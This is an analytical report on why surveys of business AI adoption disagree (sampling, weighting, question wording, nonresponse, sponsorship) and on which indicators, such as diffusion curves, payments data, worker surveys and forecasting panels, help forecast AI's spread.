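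Existing contracts would slow any cuts to AI spending. At the end of September, Alphabet had commitments to future purchases worth $924 billion, more than four times its capital spending guidance for 2026. These commitments run over several years and include energy and inventory, but they make a sudden cut difficult and would leave Alphabet with large bills if its income fell. Companies would probably cut projects without signed contracts first, so the cuts would appear in guidance for later years before they appeared in the current year's spending.

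## How far do sampling, wording and sponsorship shift the results?

Testing a forecast of AI adoption requires a figure for how many companies use AI, and surveys disagree widely about it. Allen compares three American figures for late 2025:

- about 18% of businesses used AI, according to the BTOS;
- about 41% of workers used generative AI for their job, according to the Real-Time Population Survey, a survey of individuals by the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming;
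- about 78% of workers had an employer that used AI, according to the Atlanta Fed's Survey of Business Uncertainty.

A forecast of 40% adoption by the end of 2025 would have been far too high, almost exactly right or far too low, depending on which figure an analyst checked it against.

*Measuring AI Uptake in the Workplace* (Crane, Green and Soto, 2025) found the same problem in earlier data, with adoption rates ranging from 5% to about 40% in surveys of companies and from 20% to 40% in surveys of workers. Allen counts 16 surveys in that review and dates the estimates to mid-2024. For 2025, *Measuring the Economic Effects of AI* (Goldschlag, 2026) shows a range of 9% to 78% for businesses alone. The surveys differ much less on the trend. Crane and colleagues point out that all those that track use over time show rapid growth.

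### How much does weighting explain?

Large companies use AI more and employ most workers, so weighting businesses by their number of workers gives a higher rate of AI use than counting each business equally. The table combines Allen's figures for the size of American businesses with four rates of AI use. The two higher rates are the U.S. Census Bureau's for spring 2026, and the two lower ones are assumptions.

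| Employees | Share of businesses | Share of workers | AI use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–49 | 95% | 26.6% | 18% (assumed) |
| 50–99 | 2.6% | 7.6% | 27% (assumed) |
| 100–249 | 1.5% | 9.7% | 32% |
| 250 or more | 0.9% | 56.2% | 37% |

The same four rates of use give two very different totals:

firm-weighted rate = 0.95 × 18 + 0.026 × 27 + 0.015 × 32 + 0.009 × 37 = 18.6%,

employment-weighted rate = 0.266 × 18 + 0.076 × 27 + 0.097 × 32 + 0.562 × 37 = 30.7%.

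*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) analysed BTOS replies from about 117,000 businesses between November 2025 and February 2026. According to its abstract, 18% of firms used AI, or 32% when firms are weighted by employment.

Weighting therefore explains only 14 of the 60 percentage points between 18% and 78%. Allen, writing before these results came out, thought differences in samples and weighting probably mattered most. But even if every business with at least 250 employees used AI, the table's rates for smaller businesses would give an employment-weighted total of only 66%. Reported use among smaller companies must also be much higher in the Survey of Business Uncertainty.

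Allen reports that 69.4% of the survey's respondents used AI when each response counted equally. If AI use did not vary with size among companies with fewer than 250 employees, a rough calculation from this figure and the 78% gives a rate of about 61% for those companies and 91% for larger ones. Counting each business once would then give about 61% overall, more than three times the BTOS figure. The true rate for the smallest companies is probably a little lower, since use tends to rise with size, but most of the gap would remain.

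### The same gap in other countries

Yotzov and colleagues asked the same questions in four countries and found that 69% of companies used AI on average. The rate was 78% in the United States, 71% in Britain, 65% in Germany and 59% in Australia. The average gives more weight to countries with more respondents, not to those with larger economies. The British panel leaves out businesses with fewer than ten employees, while the German one includes companies with a single employee, which may explain some of the difference between the two countries' rates.

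Britain's two official sources differ about as much as the American ones. AI use was 71% in the Bank of England's panel between November 2025 and January 2026, and 25% in the Office for National Statistics' figures for late December.

Combining older British figures with the 71% could easily create a false trend. Yotzov and colleagues cite 9% for 2023, from an official survey of management practices, and 49% for 2025, from the Institute of Directors. They also cite a 2024 survey in which 25% of companies had made specific investments in AI. Comparing the 9% with the 71% would suggest that AI use rose nearly eightfold in about two years. The only comparison that uses the same panel and question shows a rise from 61% in early 2025 to 71% at the end of the year.

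A very broad definition of AI use also leaves less growth to forecast, because more companies already count as users. Across the four countries, companies expected use to rise from 69% to 75% over the next three years, although British use had just risen by ten points in less than a year.

### What a list of technologies adds

The BTOS asks a single question about AI, while the Survey of Business Uncertainty gives executives a list of technologies and asks which ones their company uses. The list includes text generation with large language models (the systems behind chatbots), machine learning for data and images, robotics and autonomous vehicles. A factory manager who wouldn't think of an inspection camera as AI may still tick "image processing".

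| Survey question | Without employment weighting | Weighted by employment |
|---|---|---|
| BTOS: AI in any business function | 18% | 32% |
| BTOS: employees use AI in work-related tasks | 23% | 41% |
| Survey of Business Uncertainty: text generation with large language models | 46% of respondents | 54% |
| Survey of Business Uncertainty: any technology on the list | 69% of respondents | 78% |

In the Survey of Business Uncertainty, counting only text generation reduces the employment-weighted rate by 24 points. In the BTOS, asking about employees' tasks instead of the business's functions raises it by 9 points. A gap of 13 points remains between the two middle rows, even though the BTOS question in the second row covers all kinds of AI. The surveys also ask about different periods, and the BTOS question on employees' tasks covers six months.

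### The Census Bureau changes its question

A change to the BTOS question came close to an experiment on wording. Until autumn 2025 the Census Bureau asked, "did this business use Artificial Intelligence (AI) in producing goods or services?" In November it changed the ending to "in any of its business functions". According to Goldschlag, reported use rose from 10% in September to 17.3% in November.

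Some of this increase reflected real growth in AI use. Use had grown by 3.9 points over the previous year, so about half a point of growth would have been normal between the two surveys. That leaves nearly seven points attributable to the new wording, more than the total growth the BTOS had recorded in two years.

In a proper experiment, the bureau would have given each version of the question to a random half of the sample in the same fortnight. The bureau also introduced a long supplement on AI in November, and the extra questions might have prompted more businesses to report using AI. But reported use did not fall back after the supplement ended in February, so the extra questions probably had little effect.

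No single multiplier can convert answers to the old question into answers to the new one. Reported use rose by 73% across all businesses, but Allen calculates a rise of 47% in professional services and 159% in manufacturing. Applying the national figure to manufacturing would have given a rate of about 8%, compared with about 12% under the new question. Manufacturers presumably used AI in their offices well before they used it on the production line.

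Shortly before the revision, businesses expected their use of AI to rise by about 4 points in six months. Shortly after it, they expected a rise of about 3.5 points. The change in wording therefore had a large effect on the level of expected use but little effect on the predicted increase.

The financial technology company Ramp had complained about the old question for nearly a year. Its *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* argues that "goods and services" is vague to most respondents. The jump in November supports the complaint but doesn't confirm Ramp's own estimate of 46.6%, which comes from what businesses spend on AI.

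European data suggest that the revised question may still miss some AI use. The EU's survey lists eight AI technologies and asks whether a company uses any of them for any purpose. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) reports that the share of European companies using AI for any purpose is on average five times the share using it in production. If the same pattern held in the United States, where about 7% of businesses used AI to produce goods or services in early 2025, 34% would have used it for any purpose, twice the share measured with the revised BTOS question.

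The EU survey leaves out companies with fewer than ten employees, but the St. Louis Fed found that leaving them out of the BTOS made no major difference. The bank thinks the list of technologies may be part of the explanation. The European pattern may also not apply to the United States. A consultant who uses AI to write a client's report is producing a service, but may not call that a "production process". If so, the old American question already covered more than its European counterpart, and the 34% is too high.

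Surveys of workers are sensitive to wording too. The Real-Time Population Survey asks whether people use generative AI for their job, and 41% said yes in November 2025. The Pew Research Center asks how much of their work people do with AI, with answers from "all" to "none". Goldschlag reports that Pew's estimate of AI use at work was 21% in 2025 and Gallup's was 19%. Someone who asked a chatbot to improve one email could reasonably answer yes to the first question and "none" to Pew's.

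### Businesses that do not reply

About 16% of the businesses contacted answered the BTOS in the winter of 2023–24, and around 10% did two years later. The Census Bureau weights the replies to match the business population by state, sector and size. This corrects for having too few replies from small builders, for example, but not for any difference in AI use between small builders who reply and those who don't.

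The resulting error is

share that did not reply × (AI use among those that replied − AI use among those that did not).

If 90% of those sampled did not reply and only 12% of these nonrespondents used AI, a reported rate of 18% would be 0.9 × (18 − 12) = 5.4 percentage points too high. Chance variation in a sample of 20,000 is only about 0.3 points, so a larger sample with the same response rate would barely reduce the error.

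It is hard to tell whether this error makes the estimate too high or too low. Bonney and colleagues explain that businesses receive an email or letter at first and only emails after that. Those that answer may be more comfortable with technology, which would make the estimate too high. But fast-growing companies may be too busy to reply, and they may also use AI more heavily, which would make it too low.

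Nonresponse is unlikely to explain the whole gap between the BTOS and the Survey of Business Uncertainty. For the true firm-weighted rate to be 61%, about 66% of the businesses that didn't reply would have to use AI, compared with 18% of those that did. Executive panels also have a selection problem, since they include only people willing to answer surveys regularly.

The falling response rate could also distort the trend. If businesses that don't use AI stopped replying faster than businesses that use it, part of the reported growth since 2023 would come from the change in who replied.

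### Respondents who do not know

About one in ten BTOS respondents did not know in late 2025 whether their business used AI. Dropping them from the total would raise the reported rate of AI use from 18% to about 20%. Even if all of them worked at businesses that used AI, the rate would only be about 28%.

As Bonney and colleagues point out, published estimates from the Census Bureau's Annual Business Survey for 2016 to 2018 exclude businesses that answered "do not know". Comparing those estimates directly with the BTOS makes growth look slower than it was.

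The problem may be much worse in employment-weighted figures, because employees of large companies often cannot see what other departments do. In *The Impact of AI on the Workforce*, Bonney, Breaux and colleagues report that only 8% of businesses that used AI did not know whether it had performed tasks that workers used to do, but these businesses employed 37% of the workers at businesses that used AI. The 37% figure has a margin of error of about 14 points either way. If large companies are similarly unsure whether they use AI at all, the employment-weighted 32% could be well below the true rate.

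Yotzov and colleagues argue that senior executives are better placed to answer than the staff who often complete official surveys. According to Goldschlag, an analysis of BTOS replies by job, from owners to administrative staff, suggests that who responds could explain only a modest part of the difference. In the smallest businesses, the owner probably answers the survey and knows about any AI in use. Yet only about 18% of small businesses in the BTOS reported using AI in early 2026.

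Owners may know about a use of AI but not think it worth reporting. Bonney and colleagues warn that the BTOS can miss incidental use and AI built into a supplier's software. Allen adds that even with the new wording, respondents may think the Census Bureau is asking only about substantial use.

### Employees who use AI without approval

Company surveys underestimate AI use when respondents don't know about unapproved use or don't count it. Allen cites two early workplace surveys, by the Conference Board and by Microsoft and LinkedIn, that found significant unapproved use. But Allen doubts that unapproved use still explains much of the difference between surveys, because executives now report high rates themselves.

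That is a good argument about the Survey of Business Uncertainty but not about the BTOS. Anyone who uses AI at work has an employer where someone uses AI, so the share of workers at such employers can't be lower than the share who use AI themselves. In the BTOS, businesses that used AI employed 32% of workers, yet 41% of workers in the Real-Time Population Survey used it. Even when the BTOS asked about employees' tasks, the figure was only 41%, which would be consistent with the workers' survey only if every employee at those businesses used AI.

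The BTOS excludes farms and government employers, so the populations differ slightly, but this is unlikely to explain the contradiction. Either many businesses fail to report their employees' use, or the estimate from the workers' survey is too high. The contradiction disappears if Pew's 21% is used instead of the 41%.

*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* confirms that employees sometimes use AI at businesses that have not formally adopted it. Some businesses also use AI in one of their functions while none of their employees use it for tasks.

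### Pressure to say yes

People sometimes give the answer that makes them look good, which researchers call social desirability bias. Allen thinks its direction may have changed for AI. Soon after ChatGPT appeared, companies worried about security, and respondents may have been reluctant to admit using it, which would make reported use too low. More recently, senior leaders may have felt pressure to show that they were using AI to become more efficient, which would make reported use too high.

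The evidence is indirect. American executives told Yotzov and colleagues that they expected AI to raise productivity by 2.3% over three years, while American employees expected 0.9%. Allen considers this gap relevant, but it doesn't show that executives exaggerate, because they may know about plans that employees haven't heard of, or they may sincerely overrate AI.

Other answers from the same executives suggest that they did not exaggerate greatly. Across the four countries, 28% said they did not use AI in a typical working week, and about nine in ten said AI had had no effect on productivity so far. Executives who wanted to look modern would probably not have given these answers.

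Exaggeration distorts forecasts most when it changes over time. If respondents always overstate AI use by 10 percentage points, a real rise from 20% to 26% will appear as a rise from 30% to 36%, and the measured increase will still be correct. But if pressure to report AI use grows between surveys, measured adoption will rise even if actual use stays the same.

### Three ways a sponsor can raise the figure

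Companies that sell AI products or advice pay for many surveys about AI. They can influence the results without anyone giving a false answer.

A survey can overstate adoption by sampling only likely buyers. Suppose that out of 1,000 companies, 200 use AI, 200 are investigating it and 600 are doing neither. A survey that admits only companies using or investigating AI will find that 50% use it, although the rate among all 1,000 is 20%. PwC's samples and some of Gartner's had this kind of restriction. The result is accurate for the companies surveyed but misleading when a headline omits the restriction.

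Sponsors also choose the questions and the possible answers. In October 2019 the software company Adobe surveyed more than 200 American chief information officers. *Why an Artificial Intelligence Wave Could Hit the Business World in 2020* (Lambert, 2019) reports that nearly 80% planned to use more AI, including machine learning, over the next year, and none planned to use less. A company that goes from one small project to two can truthfully say it is using more AI. Almost 70% of the same executives said their companies used AI in only 1% to 20% of technology projects.

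A long list of answer options does not by itself indicate commercial bias. The Atlanta Fed sells no AI products, and its list of technologies produced one of the highest figures for 2025.

The third way a sponsor can shift the results is to publish only the most favourable ones. Suppose the true rate is 50% and a sponsor runs five surveys of 200 people each. Each survey will typically be off by 3.5 points by chance, and the highest of the five results will be about 4 points too high on average. Choosing among different questions can have a much larger effect, since the sponsor could publish either the 80% that plan to use more AI or the much smaller share that use it widely.

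Poor recruitment can inflate a survey's results, whoever pays for it. Yotzov and colleagues warn that people in paid online panels may pretend to be executives, and cite research in which impostors made up more than 80% of some samples. They apply this warning to McKinsey's 88% figure for 2025 because it came from a paid internet survey. The American and British central-bank panels recruit unpaid members by telephone, so researchers can confirm who they are.

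### Commercial and official figures compared

A fair test of sponsorship would compare surveys with the same date, company size and question. The closest available matches are rough.

| Commercial figure | Closest official or central-bank figure | Differences besides the sponsor |
|---|---|---|
| Adobe, October 2019: nearly 80% of chief information officers planned to use more AI | Annual Business Survey, 2018: under 6% of businesses used AI, but most very large ones did | Plans against use; different years |
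| McKinsey, mid-2025: 88% of companies used AI | BTOS, spring 2026: 37% of businesses with at least 250 employees. Survey of Business Uncertainty, late 2025: about 91% (estimated above) | Recruitment; wording; countries covered |
| KPMG, third quarter of 2025: 42% of organisations with revenue of at least $1 billion had deployed AI agents | BTOS, winter 2025–26: 50–60% of very large businesses in the information, professional and finance sectors used any AI | Agents against any AI; sectors; definition of size |
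| Ramp, February 2026: 48% of businesses in its data paid for AI | BTOS, February 2026: 18% of businesses used AI | Ramp's customers against all businesses; payments against answers |

The Adobe comparison shows how much company size matters. *AI Adoption in America* (McElheran, Li and colleagues, 2023) found that fewer than 6% of American businesses used any of five AI-related technologies, though most very large businesses used at least one. Businesses using at least one of the technologies employed about 18% of workers. Adobe's 80% is plausible despite the 6% because companies with a chief information officer tend to be large, and it is not surprising that most large companies already using some AI wanted to use more.

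The McKinsey figure is 51 points above the BTOS rate for businesses with at least 250 employees, but slightly below the rough estimate from the Atlanta Fed's panel. An analyst who had only the BTOS might conclude that commercial interests had inflated McKinsey's result, which would not look unusual next to the Atlanta Fed's figures alone.

KPMG's figure for agents is not much lower than the BTOS figure for any use of AI among very large businesses in the three sectors that use it most. KPMG's figure may be too high for large companies in general, unless most of the large companies using AI had already deployed agents. But a business with $1 billion in revenue is far larger than most businesses with 250 employees, and KPMG surveyed only 130 leaders.

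Ramp's figure comes from payments, so it can't be inflated by respondents who exaggerate. Goldschlag points out that the customers of a company like Ramp don't represent all businesses, so their records can't show the national rate unless they are reweighted. Ramp's figure may also miss businesses whose employees use free AI tools.

If two surveys still differ after researchers match their samples for company size as closely as possible, they measured different things or reached different people. Researchers can't tell from this comparison how much of the difference came from the sponsor's commercial interest. They could isolate that effect by sending the same questionnaire to similar companies and randomly varying whether the invitation names an AI vendor or a university. This would measure how the named sponsor affects who replies and what they say, but not the effect of selective publication.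 Sponsors would have to register their questions in advance and publish every answer for researchers to measure that.

A Cochrane review found that drug and medical device studies sponsored by manufacturers reported favourable results and conclusions more often than other studies did, and the usual checks of study quality did not explain the difference. This is not direct evidence about business surveys, but a survey can likewise follow sound procedures and still favour its sponsor through its choice of questions. The medical comparison drew on many studies of similar treatments. A similar comparison of AI surveys would be much harder because they differ so much in whom they ask and what they count.

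### When a sample of large companies is the right one

Commercial research firms can reply that they do not aim to measure the typical business. A supplier of expensive software needs to know what large companies will do, and the 0.9% of American businesses with at least 250 employees account for 56% of jobs. A survey of mostly small businesses is wrong for that purpose.

Official surveys can also be less precise about large companies than their total sample sizes suggest. The BTOS does not oversample large companies, and in late 2025 only 2.2% of its replies, about 440 of 20,000, came from businesses with at least 250 employees. A well-run commercial survey of 1,000 large companies would have a smaller sampling error for this group, although it might have larger errors from how it recruits respondents.

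AI adoption at large companies may also indicate later adoption in the rest of the economy, but AI use does not always rise with company size. In the early BTOS results, businesses with one to four employees were more likely to use AI than those with five to 99.

Even when large companies adopt AI first, their rate of use doesn't show when others will follow. In McElheran and colleagues' data, most very large businesses already used at least one AI-related technology in 2017. In early May 2026, after chatbots had made AI much cheaper and easier to adopt, still only about 20% of all American businesses used it, and about 25% did by autumn.

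## Which indicators forecast the spread of AI better?

Instead of relying on executives' answers, analysts can use growth curves, job adverts, company payments, workers' reports, usage records, sales, equipment orders or forecasting panels. How useful each indicator is depends on what it predicts, how far ahead, and whether anyone has tested it on data that wasn't used to build it.

Several of these indicators measure only the current spread of AI, which is most useful where official statistics are slow. According to Goldschlag, results from the AI questions in the US Census Bureau's Annual Business Survey are two years old when released. BTOS results, however, are less than a month old. Ramp's payments data are hardly faster. Kharazian (2026), the company's economist, published the October 2026 figure on 11 November in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*. To improve on the BTOS, an American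 indicator has to help predict the spread of AI several months ahead.

### Growth curves

New technologies often spread slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as fewer non-users remain. The logistic curve describes this S shape:

*F* = *K* ÷ (1 + e^(−*r*(*t* − *m*))),

where *F* is the share that has adopted by time *t*, *K* is the ceiling, *r* sets the speed and *m* is the date when use reaches half the ceiling. Growth is fastest at that date.

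The Bass model, which dates from 1969, adds an explanation of who adopts and why. Some companies respond to outside influences such as advertising, and others copy earlier adopters. The share of all companies that adopt in a period is

(*p* + *qF*)(1 − *F*),

where *p* is the pull of outside influence, *q* is the pull of earlier adopters and 1 − *F* is the share that has not adopted yet. Suppose that *p* is 0.03, *q* is 0.4 and nobody has adopted at the start.

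| Year | Adopted before | New adopters | Adopted after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | (0.03 + 0.4 × 0) × 1 = 3.0% | 3.0% |
| 2 | 3.0% | (0.03 + 0.4 × 0.030) × 0.970 = 4.1% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 7.1% | (0.03 + 0.4 × 0.071) × 0.929 = 5.4% | 12.5% |

By the third year, almost half of the new adopters are copying earlier ones. If *p* were zero, the model would produce a logistic curve, but it would need at least one initial adopter.

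This simple form assumes that every company eventually adopts and none ever stops. The model also keeps *p* and *q* constant, although a price cut or a much better AI system could change both. *The dynamics of innovation diffusion* (2026) reviews versions that include prices, successive generations of a product and random shocks, as well as simulations of individual adopters. These are more realistic but have more unknowns to estimate, and little data is available early in a technology's spread.

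### How high will adoption go?

The ceiling is the hardest part of the curve to estimate early on. The three logistic curves in the table differ only in their assumed ceiling. All are fitted to the 24 BTOS results from 16 November 2025 to 4 October 2026 in Kent Applied's compilation.

| Assumed ceiling | Typical error in fitting the 24 results | October 2027 | October 2029 | October 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
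| 40% | 0.5 points | 31% | 38% | 40% |
| 60% | 0.5 points | 33% | 48% | 56% |
| 100% | 0.5 points | 34% | 58% | 79% |

All three curves fit the past about equally well. Their forecasts are only three percentage points apart for October 2027, but 39 points apart for October 2031. The data slightly favour the curve with the highest ceiling because growth sped up during the year, but better AI systems could also have caused the speed-up. A ceiling of 40% looks low because adoption among businesses with at least 250 employees had already passed 40% by October 2026.

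The choice of ceiling barely affects a six-month forecast. When fitted only to the 11 results up to 5 April 2026, curves with ceilings of 40% and 100% forecast 22.1% and 22.4% for 4 October, and a straight line forecasts 22.1%. The actual figure was 24.6%. All three forecasts were closer than a no-change forecast of 19.8%, but they missed the acceleration. The businesses themselves also missed it, expecting 23% at most.

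Some forecasters borrow the speed of an earlier technology instead. Goldschlag lists several candidates:

- Electricity went from 9% of manufacturing horsepower in 1909 to 53% in 1929.
- The share of employed American adults who used a computer at work rose from 24.6% in 1984 to 49.8% in 1997.
- In 2021, 60 years after the first industrial robot, 12% of manufacturing establishments used robots.
- The share of adults using social media rose from 5% to over 40% between 2005 and 2010.

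The BTOS figure for October 2026 was also 24.6%. If AI spread among businesses at the rate computers spread among workers, it would reach about 50% in 2039. The logistic curve with a ceiling of 100% reaches 50% in early 2029. Marketing researchers disagree about whether growth rates stay the same even between generations of one technology, so the growth rate of a different technology is weak evidence of how fast AI will spread.

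Choosing the type of curve is another problem. *Technological forecasting* (Meade and Islam, 1998) identifies 29 models recommended by researchers, in three classes that differ in when growth peaks. It considers each model's fit and stability, and whether to combine forecasts from several models. The BTOS example shows why a good fit is not enough.

Little research has measured the accuracy of diffusion forecasts. *Modelling and forecasting the diffusion of innovation* (Meade and Islam, 2006) reviewed 25 years of research, but a later paper, *In Situ Technological Innovation Diffusion Rate Accuracy Assessment*, describes the literature on accuracy across technologies as "nonexistent". That paper measures the errors of the Bass and logistic models at successive points in the lives of 42 American consumer technologies. All 42 had already matured, so the test provides little evidence about how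 the models perform on products that looked promising early on and then failed.

### Job adverts and earnings calls

A company that plans to build its own AI system usually has to hire people first, so job adverts could signal adoption before it happens. *The diffusion of disruptive technologies* (Bloom, Hassan and colleagues, 2021) tracks how 29 new technologies spread across American companies and labour markets, using the text of patents, job adverts and earnings calls, in which executives of listed companies discuss results with investors.

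*The diffusion of new technologies* (Kalyani, Bloom and colleagues, 2025) found that Silicon Valley and the Northeast Corridor produced 56% of the most economically important technologies. Hiring later spread slowly to other places, over around 50 years according to an earlier version of the paper (Kalyani, Bloom and colleagues, 2023).

These results can help forecast where AI-related jobs will appear over the coming decades. They do not show that job adverts rise before AI use in the BTOS does, and a pattern that takes 50 years to unfold is little help in forecasting the next few months. Adverts are probably a better measure of AI use at scale than of any use at all, since a business can buy a chatbot subscription without hiring anyone. Earnings calls leave out private companies, which are the great majority of businesses, and executives may bring up AI because investors want to hear about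 it.

### Company payments

Ramp provides company cards and pays bills for its customers, so it can see what they buy. The Ramp AI Index covers more than 85,000 American businesses and counts a business as an adopter in any month when it pays for an AI product. In October 2026, 56.8% of the businesses were adopters.

Ramp's customers are not typical businesses. The FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026), from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, summarises the index as showing that more than half "of all businesses" paid for AI in September, but the 55.9% figure is the share of Ramp's customers. In the BTOS, 23.8% of businesses used AI that month, whether or not they paid for it.

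The true rate among Ramp's customers is probably higher still, because the index also misses AI that employees pay for themselves. The index does show that growth may be running out in the information sector, where 79.9% of Ramp's customers paid for AI in September, almost the same as in August. In construction, the share was 43.2%.

To forecast official adoption, an analyst needs the two series to move in a consistent order, but their levels can differ. The table adds a March figure from Ramp's *Business Spending Report Spring 2026* (2026) and shows the average of the two BTOS results for each month.

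| Month | Ramp: paid for AI | BTOS: used AI |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 46.6% | 17.8% |
| March 2026 | 50.4% | 19.0% |
| September 2026 | 55.9% | 23.8% |

Growth in Ramp's figure slowed from 3.8 points in the first three months to an average of about 2.8 per quarter in the next six, while growth in the BTOS doubled from 1.2 points to an average of 2.4 per quarter. This pattern would fit payments running a few months ahead of official adoption figures. But Ramp's growth may instead have slowed because fewer of its customers were left to start paying.

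The index has also given false signals. Ramp's *Business AI adoption grew 2% in July* reports that the share paying for AI slipped to 41.3% in June 2025 before recovering to 43.3%. Official adoption did not dip afterwards, rising from about 9% at the end of June (Federal Reserve, 2026) to 10% in September. In November, Ramp's figure remained at 45%, and Ramp's *Business AI adoption flatlines* suggested that another rapid rise would require a major change, such as better models. In December the share rose by 1.6 points, its largest rise since April. The index is therefore better averaged over several months.

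Banks have similar records. JPMorganChase's *Understanding AI use by small businesses* counts a business as an adopter if it has ever paid for an AI service and as a user if it pays during a given period. The adopter measure can't fall when a business cancels its subscription, so only the user measure is comparable with the BTOS.

JPMorganChase's most useful finding for forecasters is that businesses started in 2025 reached 10% AI adoption within six months, while an older group took more than six years. Adoption can therefore rise even if no existing business starts using AI, because new businesses that use it replace old ones that did not. A survey of executives this year cannot include the plans of companies that don't exist yet.

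### Workers' own reports

In the Real-Time Population Survey, about 41% of American workers used generative AI for their job in November 2025. Allen notes that growth had been strongest in the most recent quarter. AI adoption in the BTOS began growing faster a few months later, in spring 2026. Workers' AI use could plausibly rise before the official adoption rate does, since some workers use AI before their employer counts itself as a user, but this is a single case.

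Each round of the survey covers about 5,000 adults aged 18 to 64, drawn from a paid online panel, which is not a random sample. In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) weight the answers to match the population and report that the results agree closely with government surveys on employment, hours and earnings. People who join online panels may still be unusually quick to try AI.

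Since August 2025 the survey has also shown workers up to ten of the most important tasks in their occupation and asked which ones they do with AI. Four out of five occupations have adoption rates above 20%, but only one in six has a rate above 70%, and no individual task does. Workers who use AI for one task tend to start using it for others. If that continues, AI use could grow a great deal inside companies that the BTOS already counts as users without changing the official adoption rate.

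Bick and colleagues also tested exposure scores, which rate occupations by how much of their work AI could affect and are often used to forecast where AI will spread. Different scores explain between 5% and 53% of the variation in AI use across occupations, so technical feasibility is at best a partial guide to adoption. Office and administrative staff use AI less than their scores suggest, perhaps because of privacy rules or limited technical skills, while workers with a lot of autonomy use it more.

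### Usage data from AI providers

AI companies can measure exactly how much people use their systems, and several have published analyses of users' conversations. But each company's data leaves out people who use only a competitor's AI or none at all, so it cannot show what share of workers or businesses have adopted AI.

The logs are not a reliable guide to what people use AI for either. Bick and colleagues compared their survey with published data on Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot. Across tasks, the correlation between any two of the four sources was no higher than 0.4. One reason is that software classifies the conversations without knowing the user's job. It labelled more than 15% of ChatGPT conversations as editing documents, a task officially listed only for occupations that employ 2.4% of workers. Most people who edit with AI do so as part of another task,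 such as writing a legal brief.

The volume of AI use is a poor measure of how widely AI has spread, though the data are available almost immediately. Providers bill many business customers by the token, a small piece of text that a model reads or writes. Among businesses that use Ramp's tool for tracking this spending, token volume rose by 37.1% between the weeks ending 25 September and 23 October 2026, while spending on tokens rose by 8.9%. A business can multiply its token use by leaving AI agents running overnight, even if no new person or company adopts AI. Token volume is therefore a better indicator of demand for computing power than of adoption.

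### AI companies' revenue

*Introducing the Stripe AI Index* (Tedeschi, 2026) describes how the payments company Stripe tracks sales at nearly 20,000 AI businesses worldwide, limiting the influence of any one business. Their revenue rose by 103% in the year to 8 November 2026. Over the last 13 weeks, it grew at an annual rate of about 80%, down from 140% a few months earlier. The index excludes revenue that these businesses receive outside Stripe.

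Revenue depends mostly on a few heavy users. Kharazian reports that 1% of businesses provide 80% of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn from the businesses in Ramp's data. If those businesses spent 25% more, revenue would rise by

0.8 × 25% = 20%.

The other 99% would have to double their spending to have the same effect. An investor forecasting AI sales therefore needs to know what a small group of technology and finance companies will do, and the median business, which pays $16.32 per employee per month, hardly matters. Someone forecasting the share of businesses that use AI instead needs to know what typical businesses will do, because the small group hardly changes that share.

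Revenue growth has recently cooled while adoption has sped up. Adoption in the BTOS rose by 3.1 points in the 12 weeks to 4 October, compared with 1.7 in the previous 12. Falling prices can produce this pattern by attracting new customers while existing ones pay less. The slowdown in revenue growth may also be an early sign that adoption will slow. The winter BTOS results will help show which explanation is right.

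Goldschlag reports that the Census Bureau's Annual Integrated Economic Survey for 2025 is set to ask businesses what they spend on AI, which will provide an official benchmark for spending. But in mid-2026 the survey's latest available results were for 2023. With that delay, the AI spending data will be more useful for checking old forecasts than for making new ones.

### Chip and server orders

Data centre builders order chips and servers months or years before customers can use them, so these orders predict computing capacity rather than AI adoption. Alphabet's $924 billion of purchase commitments is one of the few public figures of this kind, but it covers much more than chips and servers.

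Orders have been a poor guide to how many businesses will use AI. The largest builders increased their capital spending by more than 50% in 2024, but the share of American businesses using AI rose only from 4.6% at the start of the year to about 5.7% in September. Some of the new capacity is used to train AI models and serve consumers, and the heaviest business users take much of the rest. Orders could still affect adoption indirectly, since a shortage of capacity would keep prices high.

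### Forecasting panels and markets

In a forecasting panel, people with relevant knowledge or a good track record estimate the probability of future events. For its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, the Forecasting Research Institute questions AI experts repeatedly over three years. The panel also includes 60 superforecasters, who were unusually accurate in earlier forecasting tournaments, and 1,400 members of the public.

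*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg et al., 2025) collects experts' forecasts about AI, including its effects on work and business. It found that about half of the variation in these forecasts came from disagreement between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. The panel's median forecast can therefore suggest much more certainty than its members have.

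The panel's median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040. This happened in November 2026, when a proof of the Riemann hypothesis was found with AI.

The Forecasting Research Institute's older forecasts suggest the same bias. Its *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that both groups had underestimated AI's progress on three standard tests, covering mathematics, general knowledge and reading. Its *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compares the two groups on 38 questions from a 2022 tournament with 169 participants. The two groups were about equally accurate overall, so knowledge of the subject gave no clear advantage.

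These results cover what AI can do and global risks, not how many companies use AI. Someone can underestimate how fast AI improves and still overestimate how fast companies adopt it, as Gartner's respondents did. A question about hiring will provide a closer test. The panel forecast the share of new recruits at 15 large technology companies in 2026 who have no more than a year's experience, and the median expert expected that share to stay close to its current low level.

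Panels are as sensitive to wording as executive surveys are. The updates to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* explain that the institute had to correct its report on the first results after readers objected to how it had presented one question. The question asked people to predict others' judgements rather than state their own.

Prediction markets, where people bet on outcomes, also depend on how a question is worded. Suppose that in September 2025 a market had offered a bet on whether the BTOS would show more than 15% of businesses using AI by the end of the year. The rate was 10% and rising by about a third of a percentage point a month, so a careful forecaster would have bet against it. New survey wording in November raised the figure to 17.3%, so the forecaster would have lost the bet despite being right about how fast AI was spreading.

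### Combining the evidence

None of these indicators has a long enough record to replace the BTOS expectations for forecasts six months ahead. But they can be used to adjust and check them. According to the U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis, Highfill and Samuels conclude that forecasters should allow for how inconsistent businesses' expectations have been. One way to do that has three steps:

1. Average several recent surveys to find where the trend in AI use stands now.
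2. Add the rise that businesses expect, multiplied by the average share of earlier expected rises that happened.
3. Compare the result with a continuation of the trend and with payments or usage data.

The first step takes only the current level from the trend, because extending the trend by six months and then adding the expected rise would count the same growth twice.

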